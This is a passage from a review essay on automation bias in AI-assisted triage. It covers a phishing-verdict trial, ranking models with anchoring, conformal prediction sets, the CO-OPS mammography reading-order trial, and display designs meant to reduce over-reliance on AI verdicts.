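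The total times fit this. Analysts with verdicts took 50.5 minutes to read the full queue and controls took 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). If analysts had time for only five emails, however, sorting the queue would have the same effect as closing the rest.

### Missing what the agent had cleared

The trial's most important result for accuracy is that analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were more likely to miss the one malicious email in their queue that the agent had wrongly cleared. About 26 of these 56 analysts missed it (46%), compared with about 9 of the 52 controls (17%), who read the same kinds of email without a verdict. The gap of 29 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), though it could plausibly be as small as 12 or as large as 45.

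| Emails, by the agent's verdict | Analysts who saw verdicts | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged: share missed | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared: share missed | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared: share called malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged: share called malicious | 54% | 48% |

The wrongly cleared emails were no harder to recognise than the correctly flagged ones, since Bono made both from the same small pool. The control group missed both kinds equally often, but analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed the wrongly cleared emails almost four times as often as the flagged ones. In Skitka's flight simulator, students with a monitoring aid likewise missed many more of the events that it didn't announce.

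However, the comparison with controls doesn't show that the verdict was responsible, because the email's position changed along with the verdict. A wrongly cleared email always came after at least five others, most of them malicious, and sat among 19 harmless ones, whereas controls could see the same email anywhere in the list. An analyst who had just read a long run of harmless emails might have become stricter simply because malicious ones had become rare.

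The group with the silent order had the same positions but no verdicts, so its miss rate on these emails would show whether the verdict or the position caused the increase. A rate of about 17% would mean the verdict did, and about 46% would mean the position did. Bono doesn't give the figure. The relevant table compares the analysts who saw verdicts with the controls but not with the silent-order group, although the trial's plan included both comparisons.

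The verdict probably caused most of the 29-point fall within 25 emails. That would be a surprisingly large effect of position, since in the Norwegian screening data the share of cancers that radiologists marked fell by less than three percentage points between the 10th and the 150th place in a batch. But prevalence changed much more sharply in the emails, from 80% malicious in the first five to 5% in the rest, and a missing number is not a good reason to rule out position, which Microsoft presumably has the data to check.

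### Was it wrong to follow the verdict?

A higher miss rate isn't necessarily a mistake, since the analysts knew that only about 5% of cleared emails were malicious. The next table applies each group's error rates to the 20 emails the agent cleared, and adds an analyst who always agrees with the agent.

| Approach to the 20 cleared emails | False alarms | Malicious emails missed | Points in the trial (maximum 23) | Cost if a miss equals 20 false alarms |
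|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls' error rates | 6.7 | 0.17 | 15.7 | 10 |
| Error rates with verdicts | 2.7 | 0.46 | 18.5 | 12 |
| Always agreeing | 0 | 1 | 19.0 | 20 |

Under the trial's scoring, analysts with verdicts did better on these emails than controls because they raised far fewer false alarms, even though they missed more than twice as many malicious emails. They would have scored slightly higher, and finished sooner, if they had agreed with the agent every time. By that standard, they relied on the agent a little less than its accuracy justified, and the 29-point increase isn't evidence of distortion.

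The controls' approach is better if missing one phishing email is worse than about 14 false alarms. A successful phishing attack can give an intruder access to a whole company, while a false alarm may take a few minutes of somebody's time, so a ratio well above 14 is plausible for many companies. Four points against one is a mild penalty for missing an attack, and analysts might have checked the cleared emails more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

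### Whether analysts rubber-stamped the flags

Bono also argues that analysts didn't accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking. The evidence is that they were not significantly more likely than controls to call a flagged email malicious, whether the agent was right (88% against 82%, p = 0.37) or wrong (54% against 48%, p = 0.57).

These results are too uncertain to support that. Each analyst had only one wrongly flagged email, so the true effect of a wrong flag could be anything from 13 points fewer mistakes to 25 points more. The baseline is also weak, because the wrongly flagged emails were ones for which a false reason sounded plausible, and almost half the controls thought these emails were malicious without AI help. Agreement rates also can't easily distinguish an analyst who reaches the agent's conclusion by reading carefully from one who simply copies it, since both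 give the same answer.

Analysts with verdicts also spent 53% longer on malicious emails than controls did (2.8 minutes against 1.9, p = 0.006), which suggests that they were reading the emails. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they fit the totals only as minutes.) Bono interprets this to mean that analysts used the agent's advice to decide where to look more closely.

The order is another possible explanation. Four of the five malicious emails came at the start of the sorted queue, when analysts were still learning where to find the screenshots, attachments and lists of links, and probably worked more slowly. For controls, the malicious emails were spread through the whole queue, so most came after that learning period. Comparing times with the silent-order group could again show which explanation is right, since that group started with the same emails and saw no verdicts, but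 Bono doesn't report its times by type of email.

The trial shows only that many analysts disagreed with the agent at least some of the time, since 46% rejected a wrong flag and 54% caught a wrongly cleared email. As a group, they were not following it blindly, but individual analysts may have been.

### Closing cleared emails unseen

Bono uses these results to defend the rule of closing cleared emails without review, arguing that analysts tend to agree with the agent on such emails, so having them read the emails adds little protection. But the share of malicious emails caught fell from 83% to 54%, which doesn't justify a rule that would reduce it to 0%.

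To see the rule's effect, suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious (the same share as in the trial's pool), and the agent has a precision and recall of 80%. It will flag about 118 emails, 94 of them malicious, and clear about 882, 24 of them malicious.

| Way of working | Emails read | Malicious emails found |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, read everything | 1,000 | 93–97 |
| Verdicts shown, read everything | 1,000 | 96 |
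| Verdicts shown, cleared emails closed unseen | 118 | 83 |

The first row gives a range because the paper has two slightly different figures for how many malicious emails the controls recognised. The rule cuts reading by 88% but loses about 13 malicious emails that the same analysts would have caught. To find those 13, the analysts would have to spend about 26 hours on the cleared emails, or two hours per malicious email, and would raise about 120 false alarms. Each malicious email among the flagged ones takes only a few minutes to find.

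Many security teams don't have 26 hours to spare, so the rule is sensible for them. Bono points out that some organisations might not have reviewed reported emails at all, because they found too few attacks for the time it took. Finding 83 is a large improvement on that. A company that has time to read everything, and for which one successful attack costs far more than two hours of an analyst's time, should think harder before following the rule.

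Bono also says that the productivity gains came with no loss of protection. With an agent that is 80% accurate, controls found 79% of malicious emails and analysts under the rule found 70%. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the difference was four percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.50). But this doesn't show that there is no difference, because the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8. The trial was too small to tell whether the share stayed within three points of the manual one, which was Bono's original question.

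The rule also makes the agent's mistakes hard to notice. Unless the company regularly checks a sample of the closed emails, it will learn of a wrongly cleared one only after an attack succeeds. Attackers could benefit too, since an email that gets past the agent also gets past the analysts.

### A pilot with four analysts

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested whether analysts make better decisions when models choose the security alerts they read. Four analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company reviewed sets of past alerts without seeing any scores or knowing how the researchers had chosen the alerts. For each alert, they decided whether to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further.

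The most important set held 149 alerts that both models had selected. The comparison set was a random 2,000 that neither model had selected. Of the alerts that analysts escalated, 73% from the first set were real threats, compared with 62% from the second.

That difference means very little. Only one analyst read the set of 149, and escalated 22 alerts, 16 of them real threats. Ghifiardi and Rachman acknowledge that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 42% of the time (p = 0.424), and estimate that the test had only an 18% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The gap is wider within that analyst's own work, since 51% of the alerts they escalated from the comparison set were real, but it still depends on the same 22 escalations.

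A more basic problem is that the paper's description of the selected alerts doesn't match its results table. The paper states that every alert chosen by both models was a real threat, but the table puts the share of real threats in that set at 39.6%. It also describes a set chosen by one model as free of harmless alerts, but the share there is 37.7%. The random set has 49.6%, so on these figures the models' selections had a smaller share of real threats than a random selection. Until someone explains the conflict, the results can't show whether well-chosen alerts help analysts.

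Ghifiardi and Rachman also report that analysts agreed with each other much more on the first model's alerts than on the random ones, where agreement was no better than chance. They see this as evidence that well-ranked queues make decisions more consistent. But the two sets contained different alerts, and some alerts are easier to agree on. The two analysts who read the first model's set escalated only real threats, but they missed 65% and 84% of the threats in it, so they agreed partly by dismissing the same attacks.

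None of the analysts saw a rank, a flag or a verdict, so even with more analysts and consistent figures, this design would test which alerts the models select, not how a screen presents them.

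## How many ranked items to show

A team leader who has to name the week's most serious incident could see one record, the top five or all 200. Showing one record leaves the choice to the system, and showing all of them leaves it to the leader. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, modelled the options in between. An algorithm shows its top k of n items, a person picks one of them, and the pick counts as correct only if it is the best of all n. (List length can also change how serious each item looks, but the model leaves this out.)

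### Two imperfect rankings

In the model, the algorithm and the person each put the items in an order that may be partly wrong. Their errors follow the Mallows model, in which an ordering becomes less likely with every pair of items that it has the wrong way round:

P(ordering) = e^(−φ × number of pairwise errors) ÷ Z

Here φ measures accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three records, A, B and C, from most to least serious, and each pair in the wrong order halves an ordering's probability (φ is about 0.69).

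| Ordering | Pairwise errors | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8/21 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4/21 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4/21 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2/21 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2/21 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/21 |

A comes first in the top two rows, so either party alone finds it 12 times in 21, or 57.1% of the time.

Now suppose the algorithm shows its top two records. The person, who has ranked the records independently, picks whichever of the two they ranked higher.

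| Records shown | How often | Chance that the person picks A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12/21 | 14/21 | 168/441 |
| A and C | 6/21 | 16/21 | 96/441 |
| B and C | 3/21 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 264/441, so together they find A 59.9% of the time. Donahue and colleagues prove that showing two items also beats either party alone on longer lists, whenever the two parties are equally accurate and their errors are independent. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to showing any number of items from two up to one fewer than the full list.

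### Why independent errors help

In their proof, Donahue and colleagues compare two kinds of event. In a good event, the person and the algorithm together pick the best item when the algorithm alone would not have. In a bad event, the algorithm alone would have picked the best item, but the person chooses something else. In the example, good events have a probability of 88/441 and bad events 76/441. The difference, 12/441, is the gain of 2.7 percentage points.

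Swapping the best item with the algorithm's first-ranked item, in both the algorithm's order and the person's, pairs every good event with exactly one bad event. Suppose A is the best item, the algorithm's order is C, A, B and the person's is A, B, C. The algorithm shows C and A, and the person picks A, which is a good event. Swapping A and C changes the algorithm's order to A, C, B and the person's to C, B, A. The person now picks C over A, which is a bad event.

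This swap removes one error from the algorithm's order but adds three to the person's, so the good event is four times as likely as the bad one. In each of the example's five other pairs of events, the swap removes one error from the algorithm's order and adds one to the person's, so both events are equally likely. The gain therefore comes entirely from the case where the person has the order exactly right and the algorithm has it badly wrong.

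The gain also depends on whether the person or the algorithm is more accurate. Suppose one is right 64.1% of the time alone and the other 57.1%. If the person is the more accurate one, together they are right 64.4% of the time, slightly more than the person alone. If the algorithm is more accurate, together they are right only 62.3% of the time, less than the algorithm alone. The person's accuracy matters more because the person makes the final choice, while the algorithm only has to get the best item into the top two.

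Always showing two records greatly reduces accuracy when the algorithm is much better than the person. If an algorithm that is right 90.1% of the time alone always showed two records to a person who is right 57.1% of the time, accuracy would fall to 66.9%.

### When the person follows the algorithm's order

Anchoring means forming one's own judgment too close to a value or order that one saw first. The model represents it with a weight w between 0 and 1, which changes how the person's errors are counted:

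distance = (1 − w) × errors against the true order + w × disagreements with the algorithm's order

At a weight of 0, the person judges independently. At 1, the person treats the algorithm's order as the truth, but still makes random errors around it. In the three-record example, a fully anchored person prefers the algorithm's first record to its second two thirds of the time, whichever records those are. A is first 12 times in 21 and second 6 times in 21, so the chance of picking it is

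12/21 × 2/3 + 6/21 × 1/3 = 10/21 = 47.6%

Donahue and colleagues prove that a fully anchored person always makes the result worse than the algorithm's own first choice. This holds however accurate the person and the algorithm are, for any list that has at least two items and is shorter than the full set. An anchored person's order follows the algorithm's, so making the same swap in both orders leaves the person's part of the probability unchanged. The comparison then depends only on the algorithm's errors, and the algorithm makes fewer of them in the bad event, so that event is more likely.

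Partial anchoring gives results in between. In the three-record example, the pair does better than either party alone up to an anchoring weight of about 0.24. At a weight of 0.5, the pair finds A 53.8% of the time. In simulations with five items, Donahue and colleagues found gains only when the weight was small or the list was short, and showing a single item was sometimes best when anchoring was strong. They found similar patterns with a second model, in which each party sees every item's true value plus random noise.

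### What this implies about real reviewers

Someone who always took the algorithm's first record would be right 57.1% of the time, exactly as often as the algorithm, so the theorem doesn't show that people who defer to an algorithm do worse than it does. The fully anchored person in the model does worse only because they copy the algorithm's order with added noise. If each disagreement with the algorithm made an ordering a tenth as likely instead of half as likely, they would be right 54.5% of the time instead of 47.6%.

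The theorem also compares the pair with the algorithm alone, not with the person alone. If the algorithm is right 90.1% of the time, a fully anchored person's accuracy rises from 57.1% without the list to 63.1% with it, although always taking the first item would be more accurate still.

The theorem shows that departing from a ranking helps only if the departures contain some independent information. Real reviewers' departures often do. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts rejected wrong "malicious" verdicts far more often than correct ones. Fully anchored analysts would show no such difference, because they would learn nothing from reading the items. The weight for real reviewers is probably between 0 and 1, but the model doesn't show where. Hiding the order of a shortlist might lower the weight.

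Another limit of the model is that the person can't choose items outside the top k. The algorithm leaves A out 3 times in 21, so even a perfect judge could find it only 85.7% of the time. But the restriction also produces part of the gain, because it can remove wrong items that the person would have picked. Someone whose own order is C, A, B would wrongly pick C from the full list, but will pick A if the algorithm shows only A and B. A reviewer who can scroll past the shortlist may recover a missing incident, but can also pick a wrong one that the shortlist had excluded.

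The model therefore poorly describes a queue, where the reviewer can escalate any number of records. It describes the team leader's situation much better, provided the leader only needs to find the most serious incident.

### An algorithm that makes different mistakes

Song and colleagues show that if only the best item has value, the best algorithm for helping a person choose aims to put that item first and all the others in reverse order. In the three-record example, its rankings would centre on A, C, B. It still ranks A first 57.1% of the time, but it shows A with C more often than with B. People can tell A from C more easily than from B, so the success rate of the person and algorithm together rises from 59.9% to 62.6%.

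However, the chance of ending up with C, the least serious record, also rises, from 11.6% to 18.4%. If B is nearly as serious as A, this added risk outweighs the benefit. Song and colleagues also find that misordering does harm when it affects items near the top or when the person judges very inaccurately. A company that doesn't know how its records differ in seriousness would be unwise to fill a shortlist with obvious non-incidents.

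They also consider one algorithm that serves people with different needs. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the shortlist that is best on average will suit the majority and can leave the minority worse off than if they had no shortlist. Occasionally adding an unusual item may help, because usually the few people who want it will recognise it and the rest will ignore it.

### When the person knows something else

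A person may also have good reason to pass over the first item. In *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) modelled an employer who can make only one offer, sees a ranking of candidates and knows which of them already have a job. Strong candidates are more likely to be employed, but employed candidates are less likely to accept an offer.

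Suppose only one of two candidates is suitable. The suitable candidate is free half the time, and the other is free 80% of the time. A free candidate always accepts an offer, while an employed one accepts one offer in eight. If the ranking puts the suitable candidate first less than two thirds of the time, the employer should skip the first candidate when that candidate is employed and the second is free. With a more accurate ranking, the employer should always choose the first.

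| Ranking puts the suitable candidate first | Offer goes to the first-ranked candidate | Offer goes to someone who has a job | Employer hires the suitable candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 73.5% | 10% | 33% |
| 65% of the time | 70.5% | 10% | 37% |
| 80% of the time | 100% | 44% | 45% |

Each improvement in the ranking helps the employer, and Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier prove that this holds generally for the strategies they study. The effects on others are less predictable. When accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, the first-ranked candidate is more likely to be the suitable one and therefore to have a job, so the employer skips the first candidate more often. A ranking company that measured quality by how often clients chose the first candidate would wrongly conclude that its product had got worse.

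When accuracy rises to 80%, the employer stops looking down the list, and unemployed candidates get far fewer offers. Whether this is worse for society is debatable, since an employed candidate might use the offer to negotiate higher pay. When employers prefer candidates with jobs, greater accuracy can instead reduce the share of offers that go to those candidates.

The employer in this model knows all the odds and uses them correctly, so none of these changes results from error. Real employers may misjudge how likely an employed candidate is to accept an offer, and would then make worse choices than the model predicts.

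### Several people who see the same ranking

Independence matters even more when a group decides. In *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues modelled a panel whose members each choose an answer and then see the AI system's first choice. Each member copies that choice with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps their own answer. The answer with the most votes wins.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each reviewer is right 70% of the time, and the AI system is right 80% of the time. Without AI, the majority of three reviewers is right 78% of the time. If each reviewer copies the AI system with a probability of one half, this rises to 81%. But for 15 reviewers, the same copying lowers accuracy from 95% to 82%. A large independent panel is more accurate than the AI system, and copying makes its members more likely to be wrong at the same time. With copying,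 the majority of the 15 is right only 11% of the time when the AI system is wrong.

Karge and colleagues give a condition under which the panel can withstand a wrong suggestion:

(1 − copying probability) × lead > copying probability

The lead is the share of reviewers who would choose the right answer on their own, minus the share who would choose a given wrong one. In the example, the lead is 0.4 (70% minus 30%), so the condition holds if reviewers copy the suggestion less than about 29% of the time. Below that rate, the panel's own judgment outweighs a wrong suggestion on average.

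When the condition holds for every wrong answer, their theorem gives a minimum chance that the panel is right. For small panels, this minimum is too low to be useful. With three of these reviewers and a copying probability of 10%, the minimum is 24%, while the exact chance in the model is 79%. The model also assumes that people copy right and wrong suggestions equally often, but in Bono's results, security analysts did not.

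Counting only first choices ignores how strongly each member holds their view. *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, a companion paper by Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, gives an example in which three agents score flu, cold and pneumonia by how implausible each diagnosis is. One agent prefers flu and gives cold a 4, while the other two prefer cold and give flu a 3. Cold wins on votes and also has the lowest total, 4 against 6 for flu. If the first agent had given cold a 7, flu would have had the lower total, even though two of the three agents would still have preferred cold.

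### Letting the number of options vary

A tool that always shows the top k items gives people the same number of options in easy and hard cases. Conformal prediction instead adjusts the size of each set of options so that the sets contain the right answer at a stated rate. For example, a tool might score the possible causes of a security alert. The developer takes past alerts with known causes, finds a score that about 95% of the correct causes reached, and has the tool show every cause that reaches that score for a new alert. The tool may then show one cause for a clear alert and six for an ambiguous one. A higher stated rate requires larger sets.

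*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives an example in which a system narrows a patient's possible diseases to B and D at 95% confidence. The basic guarantee is an average over patients, so it doesn't mean that this particular patient has a 95% probability of having B or D. If 90% of patients are easy cases whose sets always contain the right disease, and 10% are hard cases whose sets contain it half the time, the average is still 95%.

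The rate also depends on the past cases used to set the cut-off. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use too few past cases. With 19 past cases and a 95% target, the cut-off is the lowest score among the 19 correct answers. There is then a 14% chance that the resulting sets will contain the right answer less than 90% of the time.

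A set of options that usually includes the right answer may still not help the person choosing from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is in the set and a guesser who picks from the set at random. Suppose one method shows five options and includes the right answer 95% of the time, while another shows two and includes it 80% of the time. The expert does better with five options (95% right, compared with 80%), while the guesser does better with two (40% right, compared with 19%). The best number of options therefore depends on how well the person can tell them apart, which the inclusion rate doesn't measure.

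Set size can also affect fairness. If a system is less accurate for one group, it needs larger sets to include the right answer equally often for that group. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports that when people used conformal sets to make decisions in an experiment, the larger sets put the group at a disadvantage. For reasons like these, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, consider it still unclear how much such sets help people make decisions. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025), however, a method that used conformal sets to select a group of experts classified items better than one based on top-k sets.

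Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, used sets of varying size, although without a conformal guarantee. In their experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. At each step, the player chose one burning square on a map to put out. An AI system scored the squares, and the player could choose only those whose scores were close enough to the best one. The player had only one option when one square was clearly best, and more when several scores were close. The map showed which squares were available, but not how the AI system ranked them.

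At the best setting, players scored about 30% better than players who could choose any burning square, and 2.3% better than the AI system alone. The score depended on how much forest burned, so a 30% better score means roughly 30% less damage. Most of the 30% gain came from the AI system, which played far better than unaided players.

The 2.3% contrasts with the three-record example, where a much weaker person made a good algorithm's results worse. The difference is probably because the AI system in the game gave players a choice only when its own scores were close, so their mistakes did little harm and their judgment could still help. With a fixed k of two, players would have had a second option even when the first was clearly right.

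The size of this gain is uncertain. Straitouri and colleagues tried dozens of settings and reported the best one, which tends to exaggerate a small difference. Their p-value of 0.01 doesn't appear to allow for that. They also describe the task as a toy game. A security team could choose its own setting by varying how close the scores must be, but it would need to test that setting on new cases and count how often the right answer was missing from the set.

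## Which displays reduce the distortion

A remedy works only if it acts on the process that causes the distortion. For example, warning reviewers that a verdict may be wrong won't help with records they never open, and changing the order won't stop them from copying a wrong verdict. Researchers have tested some remedies on people, though usually not with AI-ranked queues. Others have worked only in simulations or are still proposals.

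### Shuffling within a band

A system can sort records into bands of similar scores, keep the bands in order, and shuffle the records within each band. Suppose reviewers escalate an ambiguous record 50% of the time when it is first in a band of ten, and one percentage point less often for each place further down. In a fixed order, an ambiguous record ranked tenth has a 41% chance of escalation. With shuffling, any ambiguous record in the band has an average chance of 45.5%.

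Shuffling the list keeps the disadvantage of a low position from falling on the same kind of record every week, and two reviewers who see different shuffles won't both neglect the same record. The reviewers are still as biased as before, and some record is still in tenth place. Shuffling also provides the data needed for inverse propensity weighting.

The evidence for shuffling is indirect. In the hiring experiment by Sühr and colleagues, a random order roughly doubled women's share of first choices for moving jobs, so shuffling spread the advantage of a high position more evenly. A fairness-adjusted ranking instead gives that advantage to a chosen group. Fong and colleagues found that people favoured the top of a list even when they knew its order was random, so telling reviewers about the shuffle probably won't stop them from doing the same.

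Shuffling the items within a band discards any useful information in their order. For the noisy AI judge described earlier, two transcripts' scores had to differ by about 1.2 points before their order was reliable, so shuffling within a band half a point wide would lose little. Shuffling a whole shortlist of 40 would lose much more.

### Giving two reviewers different orders

In England, two readers examine every screening mammogram, normally in the same order. If readers get worse during a batch, both will be at their worst for the same women. Reversing the order for one reader would avoid this.

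The possible gain is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each reader misses a share *a* of the cancers in the first half of a batch and a larger share *b* in the second half. Suppose also that the readers' misses are independent, and that the programme finds a cancer if either reader marks it. Then

share that both miss, same order = (a² + b²) ÷ 2

share that both miss, opposite orders = a × b

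gain from opposite orders = (b − a)² ÷ 2

If two readers each miss 10% of the items in the half of the list they read first and 30% in the half they read second, and their misses are independent, then having them read in opposite orders reduces the share of items that both miss from 5% to 3%.

The randomised trial CO-OPS tested the idea at 46 English screening centres. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read forwards by both readers, backwards by both, backwards by only the first, or backwards by only the second. A reader going backwards therefore couldn't tell whether the other reader was too.

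| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers found | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, but the trial was large enough to give a 95% confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.04 points, which excludes an increase of that size. Opposite orders also produced slightly fewer disagreements between readers, when they would have produced more if a fresh reader had often caught what a tired colleague missed.

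The formula suggests that miss rates vary too little within a batch for opposite orders to help much. British screening finds 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 2.9 per 1,000 are found before the next screening. Even if all of those later cancers had been visible at the first screening, gaining one cancer per 2,000 women would require miss rates that differed by about 30 percentage points between the two halves of a batch. In the Norwegian data, the share of cancers that radiologists marked fell by only 0.9 percentage points between the 10th and 60th places. With a difference that small, opposite orders would find about one extra cancer for every 25,000 cancers.

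The English batches were also short. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014), gives an average pace of two women per minute, so the median batch of 35 would take less than 20 minutes. An earlier study of more than 170,000 cases at one centre, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), found that the recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. It had too few cases to tell whether cancer detection also changed.

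NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* reports that readers in the CO-OPS study recalled fewer women as they worked through about 40 cases, with no effect on the number of cancers they found. This suggests that their accuracy improved and that they weren't just becoming more reluctant to recall women, so changing the order of cases had no decline to correct.

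CO-OPS is strong evidence against using opposite orders to fight fatigue in short batches. It is much weaker evidence about a queue sorted by urgency, where lower prevalence and comparison with earlier records may also make reviewers stricter. These effects could be larger than that of 20 minutes' work, and the gain from opposite orders grows with the square of the difference in miss rates.

Reversing the order took no extra staff time in CO-OPS because software did it and every case already had two readers. A company with one reviewer would have to pay for a second. That may still be worthwhile, since AHRQ PSNet's *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) summarises an analysis of more than 800,000 mammograms in which a second reader led to more detected cancers and fewer recalls. In the 200-flag case, the second reviewer would do better to read the same 40 records in reverse order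 than to start from record 200, because 40 records from that part of the list contain less than one incident on average.

### Grouping similar cases

Another way to change the order is to group similar cases. Kompaniez and colleagues explain that the visual system constantly adjusts its sensitivity to what a person is looking at. A reader who has adapted to one kind of breast tissue might therefore notice something unusual in it more easily.

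In *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) tested this with 13 experienced Dutch radiologists and 150 screening examinations, half of which showed cancer. They compared a random order, an order from least to most dense tissue, and an order in which an AI system grouped examinations that looked alike. Radboudumc's *Study suggests reordering mammograms may improve breast cancer detection* reports that radiologists were faster and more accurate with the density order. It also reports that images looked denser to them after they had started with less dense ones, as the adaptation theory predicts.

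AuntMinnie's *Mammogram reads improve when arranged from low to high breast density* reports that the density order was significantly better than the random order on every measure except sensitivity, the share of cancers found. The gain in accuracy therefore probably came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists also needed fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) with the density order, 47 compared with 52.

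Grouping by similarity did not work. With the AI system's order, radiologists made 54 fixations and read more slowly than with the random order. The benefit seems to depend on sorting by the right feature, and the researchers say that other orders, and the use of such orders in real screening, still need testing. Half of the test cases were cancers, but fewer than one in 100 screened women has cancer, so the effect on routine screening is uncertain.

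Reviewers of text don't benefit from the same visual adaptation, but grouping alerts of one type might still save them time because they could keep the same rules and background in mind. However, grouping would also put similar records side by side, which makes comparison between them more likely, and an order based on similarity or density ignores urgency.

### Asking for a judgment before showing the AI's

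Anchoring and automation bias can affect reviewers only after they have seen the system's assessment. One remedy is to have them read the item first and show them the assessment afterwards.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the placement of AI summaries in a preregistered experiment with 278 American adults. Participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each item, they read a description and rated the product, then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and rated it again. Finally, they read the other source and gave a third rating. The summaries and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes contradicted each other.

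The table shows how far participants moved towards the AI summary on a five-point scale, calculated from the paper's regression for a person with an average previous rating.

| Rating | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Likelihood of buying it | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The summary had more than twice as much influence when it came first. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, although Wang and colleagues found this in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

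Summaries may lose influence because people who have read the reviews think a summary of them adds little. The rating scale could also explain part of the drop, since someone whose rating has already fallen to 1 after bad reviews can't go any lower after a bad summary. This explanation is less likely, because the same limit should apply to reviews that come second, and they kept their influence.

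The experiment measured how much people changed their ratings right after each source, which doesn't directly show how much the order affected their final ratings. It also didn't measure accuracy. The experimenters created contradictions by reversing the meaning of real summaries by hand, so there was no correct rating to compare people's ratings with. If a summary is accurate and the four reviews are unusual, putting the summary last could make people's judgments worse.

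Participants were poor at noticing the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had influenced them more than the reviews had in 27–28%. A company that wants to know whether a verdict affects its reviewers should compare their decisions with and without it, because reviewers' own impressions are unreliable.

In experiments, people who answer before seeing an AI's prediction often stick to their answer. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, showed them an AI system's prediction, and asked again. The 85 people in the analysis changed only 11.6% of their decisions when their pay was fixed, and 16.3% when wrong answers cost them part of a bonus. Their final accuracy was 48% and 49%, no better than guessing.

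Sticking to an answer did no harm here, because the experimenters had chosen reviews on which the AI system was wrong half the time. With a good system, it would mean ignoring useful advice. Every participant answered before seeing the prediction, so the study doesn't show whether this order is better than showing the prediction first. Haduong and Smith cite more direct evidence on timing from an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which delaying the AI advice reduced anchoring.

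Having people answer before they see the AI's output doesn't protect them completely either. In the medical experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people answered first but still changed almost 3% of responses from right to wrong after seeing the AI system's analysis. That is small compared with the 29-point rise in misses in Bono's phishing trial, where analysts saw the wrong verdicts from the start. But the tasks were very different, and some of the increase in Bono's trial may have come from position, which delaying the verdict would not change.

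A reviewer who opens record 3 in a ranked queue already knows that the system rated it as serious, even if the verdict is hidden. Delaying the verdict would probably work better if the software also shuffled the shortlist and hid the ranks.

Recording a first judgment before seeing the verdict takes reviewers more time. If recording and then reconsidering it takes 30 seconds per record, 40 records will take an extra 20 minutes. Reviewers also have to read each record without using the verdict to decide where to look. Delaying the verdict for only a random sample of records would take less time and would at least show how often the verdict changes people's decisions.

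### Scores in place of ranks

Removing the rank number is one of the few changes to a list's information with direct experimental support. In Chun and Larrick's restaurant experiment, the rank added no information, and leaving it out removed a distortion. The effect may be smaller in a queue, where a reviewer decides on each record separately.

People may not know what a score of 7.2 means, so the display could add a track record, such as "3 of the last 20 records with a score like this were real incidents". But 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%, so the display should show that range as well. The experiment with potential jurors suggests that people may ignore such figures without help.

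Score bands are a compromise, but people may take the boundaries between them too seriously. A company could reduce this risk by placing the boundaries in large gaps between scores and moving them when the scores change. This proposal still needs testing with reviewers.

### Confidence cues and explanations for security alerts

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes a display that combines a corrected confidence figure, an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on the consequences of errors. It reports large reductions in missed attacks, but only in a simulation in which no analyst saw the display.

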